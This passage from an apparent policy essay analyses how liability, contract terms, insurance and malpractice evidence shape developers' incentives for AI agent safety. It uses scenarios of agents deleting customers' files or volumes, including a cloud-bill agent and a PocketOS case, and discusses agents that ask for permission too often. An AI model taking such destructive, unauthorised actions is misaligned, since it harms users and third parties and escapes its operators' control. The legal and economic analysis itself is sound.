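According to Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law*, these rules exist to make sure that people who act through others don't escape the consequences. Applied to AI agents, this usually means that the deployer or user is liable, since the agent acts for them. Liability then affects the developer only through what its customers demand.

In principle, that can work well. Using the earlier invented figures for the cloud-bill agent, suppose customers pay for all the harm and the developer earns 30% of what the agent is worth to them after damages. An agent that acts freely is worth 6, one that asks before irreversible steps 8.5, and one that asks before every step 5.8. The developer earns 1.8, 2.55 or 1.74, so it makes the agent ask before irreversible steps, even though it pays no damages. It would keep that setting until customers had to pay more than four times the harm,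 compared with about 1.3 times when the developer paid damages directly.

But the result depends on customers understanding the risk. If they expect to pay for less than about 17% of the harm, the developer earns most by letting the agent act freely. When the developer paid for harm directly, that threshold was 5%. A large company with its own security staff may judge the risk well and insist on controls, but Alice can't. A small firm like PocketOS may learn how its agent behaves only after an accident.

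Deployers also can't control an AI agent the way employers control staff. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions that are hard to interpret. Anthropic's study of permission prompts supports the doubt about monitoring. A retailer can't threaten an agent with dismissal or retrain its model, but it can restrict the agent's access or buy a different agent. Making deployers liable therefore mostly affects which permissions they give agents and which agents they buy.

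It also makes narrow written grants of authority valuable. A retailer might write that the agent may move unused files to an archive, may not delete anything, and may spend up to $500 a month. If the agent then deleted a volume, the document would help the retailer blame the developer. It would offer less protection against a seller who hadn't seen the spending limit, as in the case of Edison's company. And it might not show reasonable care toward the courier company if, as at PocketOS, nothing enforced the rules.

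Developers have the opposite interest. In Singapore's hypothetical, the supplier's terms make users responsible for whatever the agent does, including unexpected actions. Such terms may decide whether the retailer or the developer bears a loss, but they don't bind the courier company. A login without permission to delete files would have protected the courier company better than either document, because the company's records would still exist.

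## Can developers shift the cost through contracts, insurance or insolvency?

In Singapore's hypothetical case, the supplier made its users responsible for whatever its agent did, and real developers use similar terms. A developer can also pay an insurer to take on the risk, or have too few assets to pay a large award. Any of these can reduce the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay for, and in the cloud-bill example that share determines how freely the agent acts.

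### Terms of service

Developers mainly use four kinds of contract clause. In a disclaimer, the developer declines to promise that the product works. A damages cap limits what the developer owes the customer if the product fails. An indemnity is one side's promise to pay if an outsider sues the other. A duty to supervise requires the customer to check the agent's work, so the developer can blame the customer for a mistake that nobody caught.

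Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) govern individual plans, including Claude Code on those plans, and its *Commercial Terms of Service* govern business use. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals, and its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, add rules for agents.

| Terms | Who answers for what the agent does | The most the developer owes the customer | Who pays if an outsider sues |
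|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, individuals | The user | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | The user covers Anthropic |
| Anthropic, businesses | The customer, for all activity under its account | Twelve months' fees | The customer covers Anthropic for claims related to its inputs or misuse; Anthropic covers the customer for intellectual property claims |
| OpenAI, individuals | The user | Twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is more | Business users cover OpenAI |

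Suppose a programmer pays $20 a month for a coding agent, and it deletes work worth $50,000. The liability cap would be $120 at Anthropic and $240 at OpenAI. The programmer might not recover even that much, because both companies also exclude liability for lost data as far as the law allows.

OpenAI requires users of its agents to set suitable limits and to review what the agents do and send. This gives OpenAI a good argument against a customer who fails to do so, but the requirement probably prevents few accidents, since most of the testers in Anthropic's study let a dangerous command through.

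Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. A developer with such a clause can reduce its exposure by keeping an agent in beta longer, without making the agent any safer.

Contracts can also encourage customers to leave safety features on. OpenAI promises to cover some business customers against copyright claims over the output, but not if they switched off relevant safety features. A developer could similarly offer to pay for files its agent deletes if the customer had left a 48-hour deletion delay switched on. Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor OpenAI's service terms includes such an offer.

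As the cloud-bill example showed, a cap doesn't necessarily make agents more dangerous if the customers who bear the losses understand the risk. Small customers often don't understand it, and they can't negotiate the terms.

### Why the courier company can ignore the terms

A contract binds only those who agree to it, and the courier company is not a party to the contract between the developer and the retailer. It can therefore sue the developer in tort for its whole loss, even if the retailer accepted a cap on the developer's liability. The contract can only determine how the developer and the retailer divide that cost between them.

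Suppose the courier company wins $500,000 from a developer that uses the same business terms as Anthropic. Those terms require the retailer to cover outsiders' claims "related to" its inputs, and its instruction to cut the cloud bill was an input. On a broad reading, the retailer would have to reimburse the developer for the whole $500,000, because the terms' liability cap doesn't apply to indemnities. If the courier company sued the retailer instead, the cap would mean the retailer could recover at most a year's fees from the developer.

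The retailer could reasonably reply that the indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from the developer's own wilful misconduct or violation of law, and that courts are often reluctant to make one company pay for another's carelessness unless the contract clearly requires it. Even when an indemnity applies, the developer can recover only what the customer can pay. If the retailer had $100,000 left, the developer would bear the other $400,000.

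Some laws override contract terms. The EU's new product liability directive, for example, doesn't let manufacturers use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. The woman whose agent deleted her family photographs could therefore claim under the directive even if she had accepted a liability cap.

Customers may still never bring a claim. Anthropic requires business customers to use arbitration and give up class actions, and OpenAI requires the same of individuals unless they opt out within 30 days. Few people will start an arbitration over $300, so if thousands of users each lose that much, the developer may pay for only a tiny part of the harm.

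### Companies that could not pay

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages that a court could award. Shavell analysed in 1986 how this affects the care that companies take. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets, and each year there is a 1% chance that its agent causes $50 billion of harm. A precaution costing $100 million a year would halve that chance and reduce expected harm by $250 million a year, so the developer should take it. But the developer can't lose more than $5 billion, so the precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $25 million a year, and it doesn't take the precaution.

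This developer counts at most a tenth of the harm when it decides what risks to take, and less if lenders have a claim on some of the $5 billion. It also has no financial reason to care whether the accident would cost $50 billion or $500 billion.

There is a complication, which Trout credits to the economist Randolph Beard. If the developer has assets A, spends x on care and loses everything in an accident of probability p(x), it can expect to keep

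(1 − p(x)) · (A − x)

If an accident happens, the developer would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, so a dollar of care effectively costs it only 1 − p dollars, where p is the probability of an accident. If accidents are very likely, this discount could even lead a poor company to take too much care. But at a probability of 1%, a dollar of care still costs 99 cents, so the discount hardly matters for rare disasters.

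Trout asks which AI companies could pay an award of $20 billion, roughly the most that any company can insure. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to classify because they had few assets to sell but might have persuaded investors to invest more. Both have grown a great deal since.

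Trout had expected judgment-proofness to be the industry's main problem, but decided it wasn't. Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because the race for market share matters more to them. This is only an intuition, but it seems right for the largest developers.

The threat of liability is less convincing for the many small companies that build agents on someone else's model. A startup with $2 million in the bank can't pay the damages from a $20 million accident, which makes it effectively judgment-proof. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem for people who misuse AI. A lawsuit won't deter terrorists, so lawmakers and courts have to consider whether the developer should pay instead.

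### Polluting subsidiaries

A rich company can limit its potential losses by putting a risky business into a subsidiary, because a parent company usually doesn't have to pay its subsidiary's debts. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) measured how industrial pollution changed when US law strengthened this protection.

The US Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million. Some federal appeals courts used to make a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary if the parent controlled it or had the power to. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting plant itself. Little changed for plants in other parts of the country, where courts already followed a narrow rule.

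Akey and Appel used those plants as a comparison group. They subtracted the change in pollution there from the change at plants whose parents had gained protection, which removes any trend common to both groups. They also made comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that released the same chemicals. The data covered 6,953 parent companies.

Over the next five years, the newly protected plants released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. Measures to reduce pollution in the production process, such as modifying equipment, fell by 15–17%. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the companies had lowered their care level without changing their activity level. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already less able to pay, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.

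An increase of 5–9% is modest. The parents still had reputations and regulators to worry about, and the ruling only mattered if a subsidiary went bankrupt. By contrast, a later decision, *Apex Oil* (2008), made it harder to escape some pollution costs through bankruptcy. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) finds that affected companies close to bankruptcy then polluted less.

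An AI developer that moved its agents into a subsidiary might be more careful than these factories, because its customers would notice within hours that an agent had deleted their files and would know whose brand it carried, whereas buried waste can go unnoticed for decades.

### How insurance changes the developer's choice

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else will pay. Suppose an insurer covers all the harm from the cloud-bill agent for a flat premium of 1, whatever the agent's settings. The developer then earns 2 if the agent acts freely and 1.85 if it asks before irreversible steps, so the developer chooses to let it act freely.

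The insurer can prevent this by checking the settings and charging for the expected harm. The premium is then 4 for free action, 1 for the middle setting and 0.2 for constant asking. The developer chooses the middle setting, as it would under strict liability without insurance.

A simpler remedy is to make the developer pay part of each claim. If its share is 10%, it pays 0.3 more in claims under free action than under the middle setting. That is more than the extra 0.15 it would earn, so free action is no longer worthwhile even with a flat premium.

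Insurance can also make a judgment-proof company more careful. Suppose the developer with $5 billion buys $20 billion of cover at a price equal to the expected payout. The precaution that halves the risk cuts its premium from $200 million to $100 million and, as before, saves it $25 million in expected losses of its own. The total saving of $125 million exceeds the precaution's $100 million cost. However, the developer has little reason to buy the policy, since without it, it would never have to pay for most of the harm. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

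Insurers can reduce accidents by charging safer clients less, refusing cover to those that don't meet a standard, and sending inspectors. Weil and colleagues suggest linking AI developers' premiums to safety standards and certification. In one US study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer.

But an insurer wants to pay fewer claims, and it can do that without preventing accidents. Some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information after a breach. Trout therefore expects insurance to work best when liability is clear and strict, because legal tactics then save less money. Under negligence, an insurer that dominated the market might even oppose better safety practices, because once some developers adopted them, courts could expect the same of all its other clients.

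The effect of insurance also depends on the size and type of risk. People in the industry told Trout that insurers pay far more attention to policies above about $100 million. In the pollution studies Trout reviews, cover for frequent small leaks sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for rare, large ones seems to have made them more careful. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their policyholders own, do especially well. A captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, does little good because it has no independent view of the risk.

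Trout's employer would benefit if more developers had to buy insurance, but the analysis gives little reason to expect it to prevent accidents like the courier company's. Such losses are too small to justify an insurer sending an engineer to inspect the agent, and nobody knows how courts will treat them.

### AI exclusions and new policies

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI. According to Trout, brokers generally expected these policies to cover the kinds of AI accident seen so far. If a developer built the cloud-bill agent carelessly, for instance, its errors and omissions policy, which covers faulty technical work, might pay the courier company's claim.

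In 2025 some insurers began to exclude AI from their policies. They remember the 2010s, when old policies that didn't mention cyberattacks exposed them to claims they hadn't expected. The US insurer W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, produced exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

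One reason for caution is that many agents run on a few models. Weil and colleagues point out that a failure in one model could therefore affect many applications at once. An insurer that can easily pay for a thousand unrelated accidents over several years may become insolvent if it receives a thousand claims on the same day.

An exclusion removes moral hazard, because a retailer that must pay for its agent's mistakes has more reason to give the agent a login that can't delete anything. But if the retailer is too poor to pay, the exclusion leaves the courier company without compensation.

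Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover from Lloyd's of London insurers for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers insurance for AI agents and audits against its own safety standard. Both companies examine the product before insuring it, which gives developers a reason to fix faults early. These policies are too new for anyone to know whether insured agents cause fewer accidents.

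Insurance against AI catastrophes remains scarce. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge about 6–10% of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. By comparison, errors and omissions insurance for technology companies typically costs 0.3–3% of the maximum payout.

### Nuclear power's capped liability

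Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the first power plants. The US Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the industry's liability for an accident and requires operators to arrange coverage up to the cap.

Each US nuclear power site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all US reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. Above that, the industry owes nothing, and Congress would decide whether taxpayers should pay. After a serious release of radiation, victims generally don't have to prove that the operator was careless.

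Victims can therefore count on far more money than a single operator might have, but the operator's own liability gives it only a weak incentive to prevent accidents. If its reactor did $50 billion of harm to others, it would owe about $160 million beyond its insurance, or a third of one percent of the harm. It would also lose the reactor, which may be a stronger deterrent.

Other pressures partly offset this weakness. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the compulsory private cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Every operator also has a reason to care about the others' safety, because it would have to help pay for their accidents. By contrast, Trout expects the worst moral hazard from funds such as the one for US oil spills, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel that careful and careless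 oil companies pay at the same rate.

Trout wants the leading AI developers to form a mutual insurer for catastrophes, as nuclear operators eventually did for some of their risks. Each developer would then have a financial interest in its rivals' safety. But inspection would be harder to arrange than in nuclear power, because electricity companies often serve different regions, while AI developers compete for the same customers and keep the details of their models secret from one another.

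## Does malpractice liability make medicine safer or only more cautious?

Doctors have faced negligence claims for far longer than AI developers have. Patients have sued about 31% of US physicians at some point, and most physicians carry insurance against such claims. Studies of how physicians respond to the threat of damages are the largest body of evidence on how that threat affects skilled people who make risky decisions.

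Defensive medicine is care that a doctor gives or withholds mainly to avoid being sued. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review that a hospital association helped fund, describes two forms. "Positive" defensive medicine means ordering tests and treatments the patient doesn't need. "Negative" defensive medicine means avoiding risky procedures, or the patients who need them. A surgeon who turns away a frail patient may never be sued over it, even if the operation was the patient's best chance.

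An extra test sometimes finds a disease, so it isn't always over-caution. To tell useful tests from overly cautious ones, researchers have to measure what happens to patients as well as what their care costs.

### Why researchers study changes in the law

In surveys, many doctors report practising defensively. But a doctor who orders a scan may be worried about the patient, afraid of a lawsuit and glad of the fee all at once, and a questionnaire can't separate these motives. The Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group that opposes limits on malpractice suits, attributes excess testing to workload and revenue. Doctors also have an interest in the answer, because the American Medical Association campaigns for such limits. They may misjudge the threat of a lawsuit too, as *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020) points out that physicians tend to know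 the law incompletely and respond poorly to real differences in their exposure to liability.

Changes in state law provide a better test. Since the 1970s, most US states have passed "tort reforms" that limit lawsuits. The best-studied reform is a cap on non-economic damages, which compensate for losses such as pain and suffering. Researchers compare trends in states that adopted a reform with trends in states that didn't, as Akey and Appel did with polluting factories. This is more reliable than comparing states with and without caps in a single year, because those states may differ in many other ways.

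### Heart patients and soldiers

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, used this method on nearly all elderly patients treated in hospital for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990 under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. In states that directly limited liability, for example by capping damages, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5–9% relative to other states. Deaths and serious complications within a year hardly changed.

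*The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (Kessler 1999), a later summary, put the cost of the extra treatment at more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year. The savings were larger for patients with less severe heart disease, where doctors have more room for judgment. Kessler argues that malpractice insurance could make doctors careless, because it protects them from most of the cost of injuries, while health insurance could make them too careful, because it pays for the tests. For these heart patients, the second effect seems to have been stronger.

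These results may not apply to other patients or later decades. Kessler and McClellan found that caps saved less where insurers already controlled spending tightly. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite two later studies in which caps raised Medicare spending on doctors' services and left hospital spending about the same. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine, Revisited* discusses one possible reason, which is that doctors who no longer fear lawsuits take on risky patients and procedures they used to avoid.

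A damages cap only weakens the threat of a lawsuit, but Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a setting where there was no such threat. Under a 1950 Supreme Court ruling, American service members could not sue the government over negligent care in military hospitals, a rule that *Captive to Negligence* (Boerger, 2023) criticises. Family members treated there could sue, as could service members whom the military sent to civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber's data cover nearly 12 million people and end in 2013, before Congress created an exception to the ruling.

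Military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways besides liability, so Frakes and Gruber used patients who could sue in both places to remove those differences. In simplified form, the effect of immunity is

(service members on base − service members off base) − (others on base − others off base)

where each term is the average amount of care. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved service members from places where they couldn't sue to places where they could. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), both approaches showed that patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less hospital care. They had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that their health suffered, though they did not consider this conclusive.

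Service members are healthier than most patients, so poor care may do them less visible harm. The method may also understate defensive medicine. If doctors on a base form cautious habits while treating families who can sue, they probably treat service members the same way. Still, a 5% effect is modest for a complete removal of liability. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the researchers agree that defensive medicine has a limited effect on total US health spending.

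### Two reforms with opposite effects on births

*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006; revised 2008) found that caps on non-economic damages increased the number of caesarean sections American obstetricians perform. That number is far higher than public health officials recommend, and many people blame fear of lawsuits. If they were right, limiting liability should have reduced the number of caesareans.

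Their explanation starts from the fees. A caesarean pays the doctor roughly twice as much as a normal delivery and often takes less time. In their model, a doctor who makes a harmful error with probability α, and expects each error to cost H in legal trouble, maximises

B − H · α

where B is the benefit to the doctor of the chosen treatment, after subtracting the effort of being careful. Suppose that in a borderline case a caesarean is worth $1,000 more to the doctor than waiting, but raises the chance of an error from 2% to 3%. (These figures are invented.) If an error costs the doctor $150,000, the extra risk costs $1,500, so the doctor waits. If a cap reduces the cost of an error to $80,000, the extra risk costs only $800, and the doctor operates.

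The second reform concerned joint and several liability, a rule that lets a victim of several wrongdoers collect the whole award from any one of them. Patients usually collect from whoever has the most money. In the reforms that Currie and MacLeod studied, a defendant had to be at least 50% responsible before it could owe the full amount. The older rule spreads liability between doctors and hospitals, so that a doctor's expected liability is roughly

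λ × (cost of the doctor's own errors) + (1 − λ) × (cost of the hospital's errors)

The reform raises λ, so doctors gain more by avoiding their own mistakes. Currie and MacLeod therefore predicted that the reform would have the opposite effect of a cap.

They tested this on a 10% sample of births from 1989 to 2001 in states whose laws had changed:

| Reform | Caesareans | Preventable complications |
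|---|---|---|
| Cap on non-economic damages | up about 5% | up about 6% |
| Limit on joint and several liability | down about 7% | down about 13% |

Neither reform affected complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as a baby in the wrong position, or the scores that hospitals use to rate newborns' health. Most of the new laws applied to all kinds of lawsuits, so legislators were probably not reacting to trends in obstetrics. The timing also fits, because doctors can face uncapped damages for earlier births when a court strikes down a cap, and caesareans began to fall in the year before courts removed caps.

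The results for caps are less secure than those for limits on joint liability. The cap results depend on analysing the reforms together, and the rise in complications becomes less certain if the analysis leaves out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. Courtemanche and Garuccio list five studies in which caps had no detectable effect on caesareans, at least for a major group of patients, and two of those found fewer caesareans among lower-risk mothers. By contrast, Frakes and Gruber found more caesareans among military patients who couldn't sue. For limits on joint liability, six findings show better obstetric outcomes, three show no effect and none show worse outcomes.

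So liability can discourage profitable but risky procedures while encouraging profitable, safe tests. Asking whether it makes doctors "more cautious" in general misses this difference.

### Do patients suffer more injuries when liability falls?

*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that liability prevents injuries. Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped non-economic damages between 2003 and 2005. Zabinski and Black compared hospitals in those states with hospitals in 26 states whose laws on caps didn't change. They used 22 indicators of patient safety, such as accidental cuts and objects left in the body after surgery. Each event is rare, so they combined the indicators to make a general decline in safety easier to detect.

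*The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) describes a study whose main estimate is that preventable injuries rose by 16% after caps on malpractice damages took effect. Malpractice payouts per physician fell by 31%. Needleman, a health policy professor, uses the study to argue for raising California's cap and considers this the study most likely to detect deterrence if it exists.

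Law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom was more cautious when she reviewed an earlier draft for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. The indicators come from hospital billing records, which miss many injuries, and something else may have changed in those five states. The draft did explain why other studies might have missed the effect. Earlier researchers had mostly counted deaths soon after a reform, but safety declined gradually and the additional mistakes were seldom fatal.

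Most other research has found little or no deterrence. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies published since 1990, including an earlier version of Zabinski and Black's. Some studies appear in more than one row:

| What the studies measured | Studies | No sign that more liability improved care |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 16 | 9 |
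| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 |
| Other measures, such as surgical complications | 12 | 7 |

Even the positive findings were often weak. In one study of births, 3 of 56 statistical tests gave a significant result, about as many as chance alone would produce, and one of the three suggested that more liability made care worse. In Zabinski and Black's study, by contrast, 62 of 93 tests of non-fatal injuries outside obstetrics pointed to deterrence. Mello and colleagues called the study an outlier but found no obvious flaw in it apart from its narrow focus on damage caps.

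The main objection to the review is that failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there is none. A small study of rare injuries could easily miss a 16% increase. The studies also measured liability in very different ways, from insurance premiums to minor legal reforms, and Sage and Underhill suspect that considering them together biased the review toward finding no effect. Needleman goes further and claims that the estimates in all but one of the tort reform studies were at least consistent with worse care after liability fell. That seems overstated, since the review lists several results in the opposite direction, including Currie and MacLeod's on joint liability.

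Courtemanche and Garuccio's newer review doesn't settle the question. They conclude that caps reduce some kinds of treatment without generally harming patients, and infer that the lost treatment was defensive. This inference has the same weakness, because it relies on studies that failed to detect harm. Outside obstetrics, two studies found more injuries or deaths from medical complications after caps took effect.

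The evidence suggests that modest changes in malpractice liability have at most a modest effect on safety, and that this effect is more likely to appear in non-fatal injuries than in deaths. Almost all of these studies compare places with more liability to places with less, so they can't show what medicine would be like without it. The military study comes closest, and it found no measurable harm, but military doctors still answer to superiors and professional standards.

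The legal standard of care may matter more than how much a careless doctor pays. Some states that had judged doctors by local custom later adopted national standards. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found signs that care improved where this change raised the standard. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that the gains came in places where care had been poor. Frakes and Jena found no decline in care where the standard fell or where states capped damages. A clear and demanding standard may work partly because doctors learn from it what good practice is.

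### Why the threat reaches doctors so weakly

In Shavell's model, only careless people pay for the harm they do. Malpractice law works very differently. Kessler reports that only one in 15 patients injured by negligence receives compensation, and that five-sixths of the cases that end in compensation show no evidence of negligence. Claims take about four years to resolve. A doctor who learns in 2026 that a patient has won a claim over an operation in 2022 may reasonably doubt that the result offers much guidance on how to operate now.

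Insurance weakens the threat further. Insurers usually set a doctor's premium by specialty and area, so a careless doctor pays about the same as careful colleagues. Doctors can't insure against the time, stress and damage to their reputation that come with being sued, and careful doctors who are sued bear these too. That may explain why doctors fear lawsuits so much but don't become measurably safer. Kessler estimates that cutting the burden of legal defence by a quarter would reduce treatment of elderly heart patients by about 6%, without worsening outcomes.

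Some errors are also momentary lapses, like picking up the wrong syringe. Nobody chooses to make these errors, so the threat of damages can't deter them. Mello and colleagues suggest shifting liability from individual doctors to hospitals and similar organisations, which can redesign procedures so that lapses do less harm. Organisations are also sued more often than individual doctors, and their premiums usually depend on their past claims.

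### How anaesthetists used the claims against them

Anaesthesia is the best-known case of lawsuits helping to make medicine safer. In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began its Closed Claims Project to study malpractice claims that had ended, whether by a judgment, a settlement or the patient giving up. Malpractice insurers opened their files, and anaesthetists read the medical records, testimony and expert opinions, then recorded on a standard form what had gone wrong.

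A single hospital might see a disastrous anaesthetic accident once in several years, too rarely to notice a pattern, but the insurers' files contained hundreds. About a third of the first 1,541 claims involved breathing problems. Typically the anaesthetist had given the patient too little air, struggled to insert the breathing tube, or put it into the gullet instead of the windpipe. The reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented nearly three-quarters of these injuries.

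Two devices could provide it. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and measures oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which shows almost at once whether the tube is in the right place. Harvard's teaching hospitals had already adopted monitoring standards in 1985, after their shared insurer noticed how much it was paying for anaesthetic accidents. The Society adopted national standards in 1986 and later added the oximeter. Harvard's insurer was a captive, a type that Trout expects to do little for safety, but it had useful claims data and its owners were able to act on it.

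Deaths from anaesthesia fell, but estimates of the decline differ. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported a drop from about two deaths per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000. The anaesthetist Robert Lagasse later disputed this and put the rate at roughly one in 13,000. The estimates depend heavily on which deaths are attributed to the anaesthetic rather than to the surgery or the illness.

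It is even harder to say how much of the improvement came from liability. Drugs, training and equipment all improved in the same years, and anaesthesia also became safer in countries where patients sue less. A Danish trial randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without a pulse oximeter. The device helped staff detect many more episodes of low oxygen, but deaths did not differ significantly between the two groups. In 2006 the Closed Claims Project's researchers reported that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had been falling since 1975, apparently for reasons unrelated to the new monitors.

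The project shows that lawsuits can produce useful information. Costly claims gave insurers and anaesthetists a reason to investigate accidents, and the legal process had already collected the evidence. They could learn from the files how accidents happened but not how often, because most injured patients never sue and nobody knew how many anaesthetics had gone well.

### What carries over to AI agents

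Extra tests cost doctors very little, because the patient's insurer pays for them and many doctors earn a fee. Doctors order extra tests even without the fee, since military doctors are mostly on salary and still ordered more tests for patients who could sue. It seems to matter more that someone else pays for the caution. An AI developer bears much more of that cost. In the cloud-bill example, constantly asking for permission cost the developer more than a third of its earnings. Predictions based on medicine are therefore likely to overestimate how far liability would push developers toward such constant requests.

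The evidence from malpractice may be a better guide to precautions that users hardly notice, such as warnings in the documentation, or that someone else pays for. A developer that charges by computing use could earn money when an agent checks its work three times, as a doctor does from a test. If the user's employer pays the bill, the user has little reason to object.

The caesarean is a closer parallel to an agent that acts freely. Both pay better than the careful alternative and can be riskier in borderline cases. If Currie and MacLeod are right, a cap on damages would make developers more willing to let agents act without asking. Their other result is relevant to the courier company. Suppose the developer built a careless agent and the retailer was careless about the login it gave the agent. If the developer had to pay only for its own share of the fault, its liability would depend more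 on its own design and less on its customers' mistakes. But if the retailer went bankrupt, the courier company would lose the retailer's share of the damages.

Developers should also respond to liability more strongly than doctors do, because their important decisions are deliberate and apply to every copy of the product. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong volume once in 50,000 tasks. A single user might never see this, but a developer whose customers run ten million tasks a month would have 200 wrongful deletions to study. One design change could prevent most of them, whereas a surgeon cannot correct a lapse that way. Scale also makes over-caution more disruptive, since one badly chosen confirmation step would interrupt users millions of times.

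This advantage disappears if victims don't file claims. Engstrom estimates that about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, which is lower than Kessler's figure of one in 15 (about 7%) who receive compensation. The cloud-bill developer's 5% threshold for letting its agent act freely lies between those two figures. People who lose files may be even less likely to sue than injured patients.

AI developers also lack anything like the anaesthetists' shared files. Each company can study its own logs, but private arbitration and confidential settlements keep the details of many disputes from its rivals. Insurers could collect claims from several developers and publish the patterns without naming anyone, but it is difficult to gather enough claims to study while many insurers exclude AI from their policies.

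## When has liability driven useful products off the market?

Liability has led some makers of light aircraft, vaccines and implant materials to leave the market. A manufacturer may stop selling a product even if it does far more good than harm, as in the earlier example of a server agent for small clinics. Doctors who fear lawsuits order extra tests or avoid risky patients, but few give up medicine. Makers of medical scanners also stayed in the market, and they responded to a safety scare by inventing safer scanners.

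### The collapse of light aircraft production

General aviation covers civil aircraft that airlines don't fly, most of them small propeller planes. US manufacturers sold 17,811 of these aircraft in 1978 and 1,143 in 1988. Cessna, one of the largest makers, suspended most of its propeller models in 1986, and its chief executive said it would resume production if liability law improved. Piper, another large maker, later went bankrupt.

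Meanwhile, the industry's cost of defending and paying claims had risen from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, according to *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010). Much of this money never reached victims. From 1971 to 1976 the manufacturer Beech spent $18 million on insurance and legal defence, and claimants received about $3 million of it.

Aircraft also last for decades. Victims could sue over any aircraft a company had ever made, and Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 working paper *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* notes that thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. These old aircraft can't fully explain why Cessna stopped making new ones, because it could be sued over a 1946 model whether or not it sold anything in 1986. Stopping production avoided only the lawsuits that might have arisen from new aircraft over the following fifty years.

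Other causes probably contributed, including the deep recession and very high interest rates of the early 1980s and the many good used aircraft on the market. *A Policy Investigation of Product Liability* (1993) accepts that several factors may have played a part, and describes liability costs only as "claimed to be the most significant". Manufacturers had an interest in that claim because they were asking Congress for protection.

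In 1994, the General Aviation Revitalization Act barred most suits against manufacturers over aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats and were at least 18 years old. Each new part had its own 18-year period. About two-thirds of the fleet was already that old, and in 1997 Cessna's general counsel estimated that the number of new lawsuits had more than halved. Cessna and Piper resumed making small aircraft.

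However, production never returned to its 1970s level and prices kept rising, according to the encyclopedia entry *General Aviation Revitalization Act*. This suggests that liability was only part of the problem, but it isn't conclusive. There were fewer pilots by the 1990s, and a market that has shrunk for fifteen years may not recover even after the original cause is gone.

The fall in aircraft sales may have caused deaths. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that an ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000, because people kept flying old aircraft instead of buying new ones. High prices also led more people to buy homebuilt aircraft, which crash more often. Nelson and Drews attribute a 90% fall in sales to liability costs, but if the recession caused some of that fall, liability is less to blame for the accidents.

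### Owners who could no longer sue

The 1994 Act let economists study how liability affects the people who use a product, separately from its effect on the manufacturer. Usually both change their behaviour at once. But a manufacturer can't redesign an aircraft it sold 18 years ago, so if accidents changed when an aircraft passed that age, the cause was probably something its owner or pilot did.

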